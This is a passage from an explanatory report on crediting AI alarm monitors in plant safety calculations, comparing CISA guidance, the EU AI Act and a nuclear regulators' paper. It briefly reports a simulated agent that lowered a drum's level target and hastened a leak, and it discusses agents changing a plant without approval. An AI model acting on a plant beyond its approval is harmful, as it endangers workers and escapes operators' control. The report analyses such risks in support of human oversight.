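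In practice, an owner could claim little of the AI's benefit. A failure probability of 2.5 percent falls in SIL 1, so the owner would have to show that the whole function, including the AI and the operator, meets the standard. Without that proof, the credit stays at a factor of ten, the same as without the AI. The 0.5 percent figure falls in SIL 2, which the guidance does not allow for an operator's response.

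A good AI's miss rate would be hard to prove, which helps justify that limit even if it seems strict. Showing with 95 percent confidence that an AI misses no more than 5 percent of events would take about 60 consecutive realistic tests without a miss, by the rule used earlier for FirstEnergy's alarm software. The result would apply only to events like those in the tests.

An AI monitor could cause a plant to lose risk-reduction credit it already has for its alarms. If a plant claims that an alarm reduces risk by more than a factor of ten, EEMUA's guidance, as HSE summarises it, requires the alarm to stay on view for as long as it is active and to have a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same. Software that hides such an alarm under a heading breaks the visibility rule, and advice that changes as the situation develops is hard to reconcile with a fixed response.

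An AI that closes a valve without the operator is not part of an alarm response, because HSE specifies that the operator's part is "not automated". The owner would have to assess the AI as automatic protection, and could claim at most a tenfold risk reduction for it unless it complies with IEC 61511.

An AI that can act on the plant can also start upsets. In the Imperial simulations, an agent made a leaking drum run dry sooner by lowering the drum's level target. If an AI's mistakes started a dangerous event once in ten years, the initiating frequency in the example would double to 0.2 a year, and the drum would overflow twice as often. Crediting the AI with catching its own mistakes would also be hard to justify, since the guidance allows people such credit only when a detailed analysis supports it.

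### Three documents on AI

Most of the guidance described so far predates current AI. Three newer documents deal with AI directly, but only the European Union's AI Act is law. The Act dates from 2024, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended it in July 2026. In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA is the US cybersecurity agency, and operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States set out their views in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024).

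| Document | Binding? | Whom it addresses | Human oversight | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA guidance | No | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure | Keep people involved in critical decisions; limit AI control without them | Return to ordinary automation or manual control |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Providers and users of high-risk systems | People must be able to override or stop the AI | Systems must withstand faults, for example through backup plans |
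| Nuclear regulators' paper | No | Developers, nuclear licensees and regulators | Discusses human factors; sets no requirement | Discusses the consequences of failure; sets no requirement |

### Language models and safety decisions

The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. They advise owners to first consider whether established technology would do the job. Alhazmi's simulations, in which full conventional control outperformed the language models, support that advice.

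What counts as a safety decision is less clear. Honeywell's use of a small language model to draft responses, which experts check before operators can use them, seems compatible with the guidance. So does software that summarises alarms, since CISA and its partners list supporting operators' decisions as a possible use of AI. During an alarm flood, though, an operator with a few seconds to read a summary may in effect let the software decide. An agent that changes the plant without approval conflicts with the advice to limit active control by AI unless a person is in the loop. The agencies warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

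Owners should decide in advance how badly an AI may perform before the plant returns to systems without AI. Emergency procedures should cover the AI's failure and explain how to bypass it. The agencies also want buyers to negotiate control over when AI features are on or off, and want suppliers to tell customers if they discover that an AI can give improper advice.

This plan depends on operators noticing that the AI has failed. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators took almost an hour and a half to notice that their alarm software had failed. The plan also depends on operators who can still run the plant without the AI. The agencies recognise that relying on AI may erode manual skills, and recommend training operators to check its output against other sensors and their own senses. But the guidance is voluntary and doesn't specify how often to repeat the training.

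### The EU's narrow definition of a safety component

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. It applies to suppliers anywhere in the world that sell in the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), including American companies such as Honeywell and Emerson.

According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), an AI system falls into the high-risk category for critical infrastructure only if it meets three conditions:

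- it is a safety component
- it helps run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity
- the organisation using it is one that the authorities have designated as a critical entity

A power grid could easily qualify, but a refinery or chemical plant normally would not, because its sector is not on the list. An AI monitor there could still be high-risk under a separate category that covers safety components of products EU safety law already regulates.

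The July amendment also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". The European Parliament and Council explain that an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it serves only to assist users, improve performance or automate work. The classification therefore depends largely on how a supplier describes its product. For example, a supplier could market software that summarises alarms as user assistance, even if operators rely on it to prevent an explosion.

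The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* are hard to reconcile. An AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdowns, is high-risk, but an AI that warns a grid control room of a coming outage and leaves the operator to act is not. The Commission reasons that the warning is one of several precautions and that a false warning would not itself cause an outage.

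That reasoning covers false warnings but not missed ones. FirstEnergy's alarm software also only informed its operators, and the absence of alarms helped convince them that nothing was wrong. Functional safety guidance treats the alarm and the operator as parts of one safeguard, so the same AI could be essential to a plant's safety calculation and still fall outside the Act's high-risk category. The examples come from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), issued in May, which state that they are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

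For systems that qualify, the Act's requirements are fairly close to what an alarm engineer would want. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Article 15 requires robustness against errors and faults, which backup or fail-safe plans may help provide. Article 26 requires users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A stop button would meet only part of these requirements, and an operator who presses it during an upset still has to control the plant.

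None of these duties applies yet. For critical infrastructure, they were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027. Safety components of regulated products already had a later date, which DLA Piper says is now 2 August 2028. One reason for the delays was the late arrival of technical standards that suppliers need to comply.

Infrastructure systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. A private grid company that installs an AI monitor in 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. It would still have to support its staff in learning about AI, because that duty covers every organisation that provides or uses an AI system.

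### What the nuclear regulators consider

The three nuclear regulators say their paper sets no requirements and is not guidance. Existing nuclear safety law still applies to a plant that installs AI, but the paper adds no new duties. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* (2024) describes the paper as a step towards letting operators use AI where that is safe and secure.

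The paper's approach is still useful. According to NEI Magazine's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines*, it considers how to manage an AI system based on the system's autonomy and the consequences of its failure. On that basis, an AI that controls reactor cooling would need far more scrutiny than one that predicts when a spare pump needs maintenance. An AI that only summarises alarms has little autonomy, but the consequences could be severe if it hid a critical alarm. Judging it by those consequences would identify a risk that the EU's test of intended purpose may miss.

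In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, the regulators also call the pace of AI development "somewhat antithetical" to the nuclear industry's slow and methodical approach to change. By 2023, the US regulator was already preparing for AI and expected licence applications involving it within a few years, according to Nuclear News' *NRC issues strategic plan for reviewing AI in nuclear applications* (2023).

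### Where the standards run out

CISA and its partners note that current international standards for AI mostly suit office and business computing rather than plant control, and that AI may not meet the safety standards critical infrastructure requires. The three technical documents they recommend all concern security, so they could help a plant stop an attacker from tampering with its AI monitor, but engineers could not use them to determine how often the monitor is allowed to miss a blocked outlet.

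Functional safety methods do not fit learning systems well either. Engineers can use the records of similar switches to estimate how often a level switch will fail, and regular tests show whether it still works. A trained model can pass every test and still misjudge an unfamiliar combination of faults, possibly every time it occurs. Its average miss rate is therefore a poor predictor of how it will handle the events that matter most.

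Under HSE's guidance on simpler safety functions, sites should control access to their software and manage every change to it. Retraining a model on new plant data can change its behaviour without anyone editing its program. The owner would have to decide which updates count as modifications and whether each one requires another 60 tests.

The alarm standards mention some AI techniques, but the limits on credit assume an alarm with a defined response and a person who carries it out. For now, the cautious choice is to enter the AI's probability of failure as 1, which gives it no credit. The operator's assumed failure probability of 0.1 would also need evidence from people who normally work with the AI. About 30 consecutive realistic drills completed without the AI and with no failures would support that figure.
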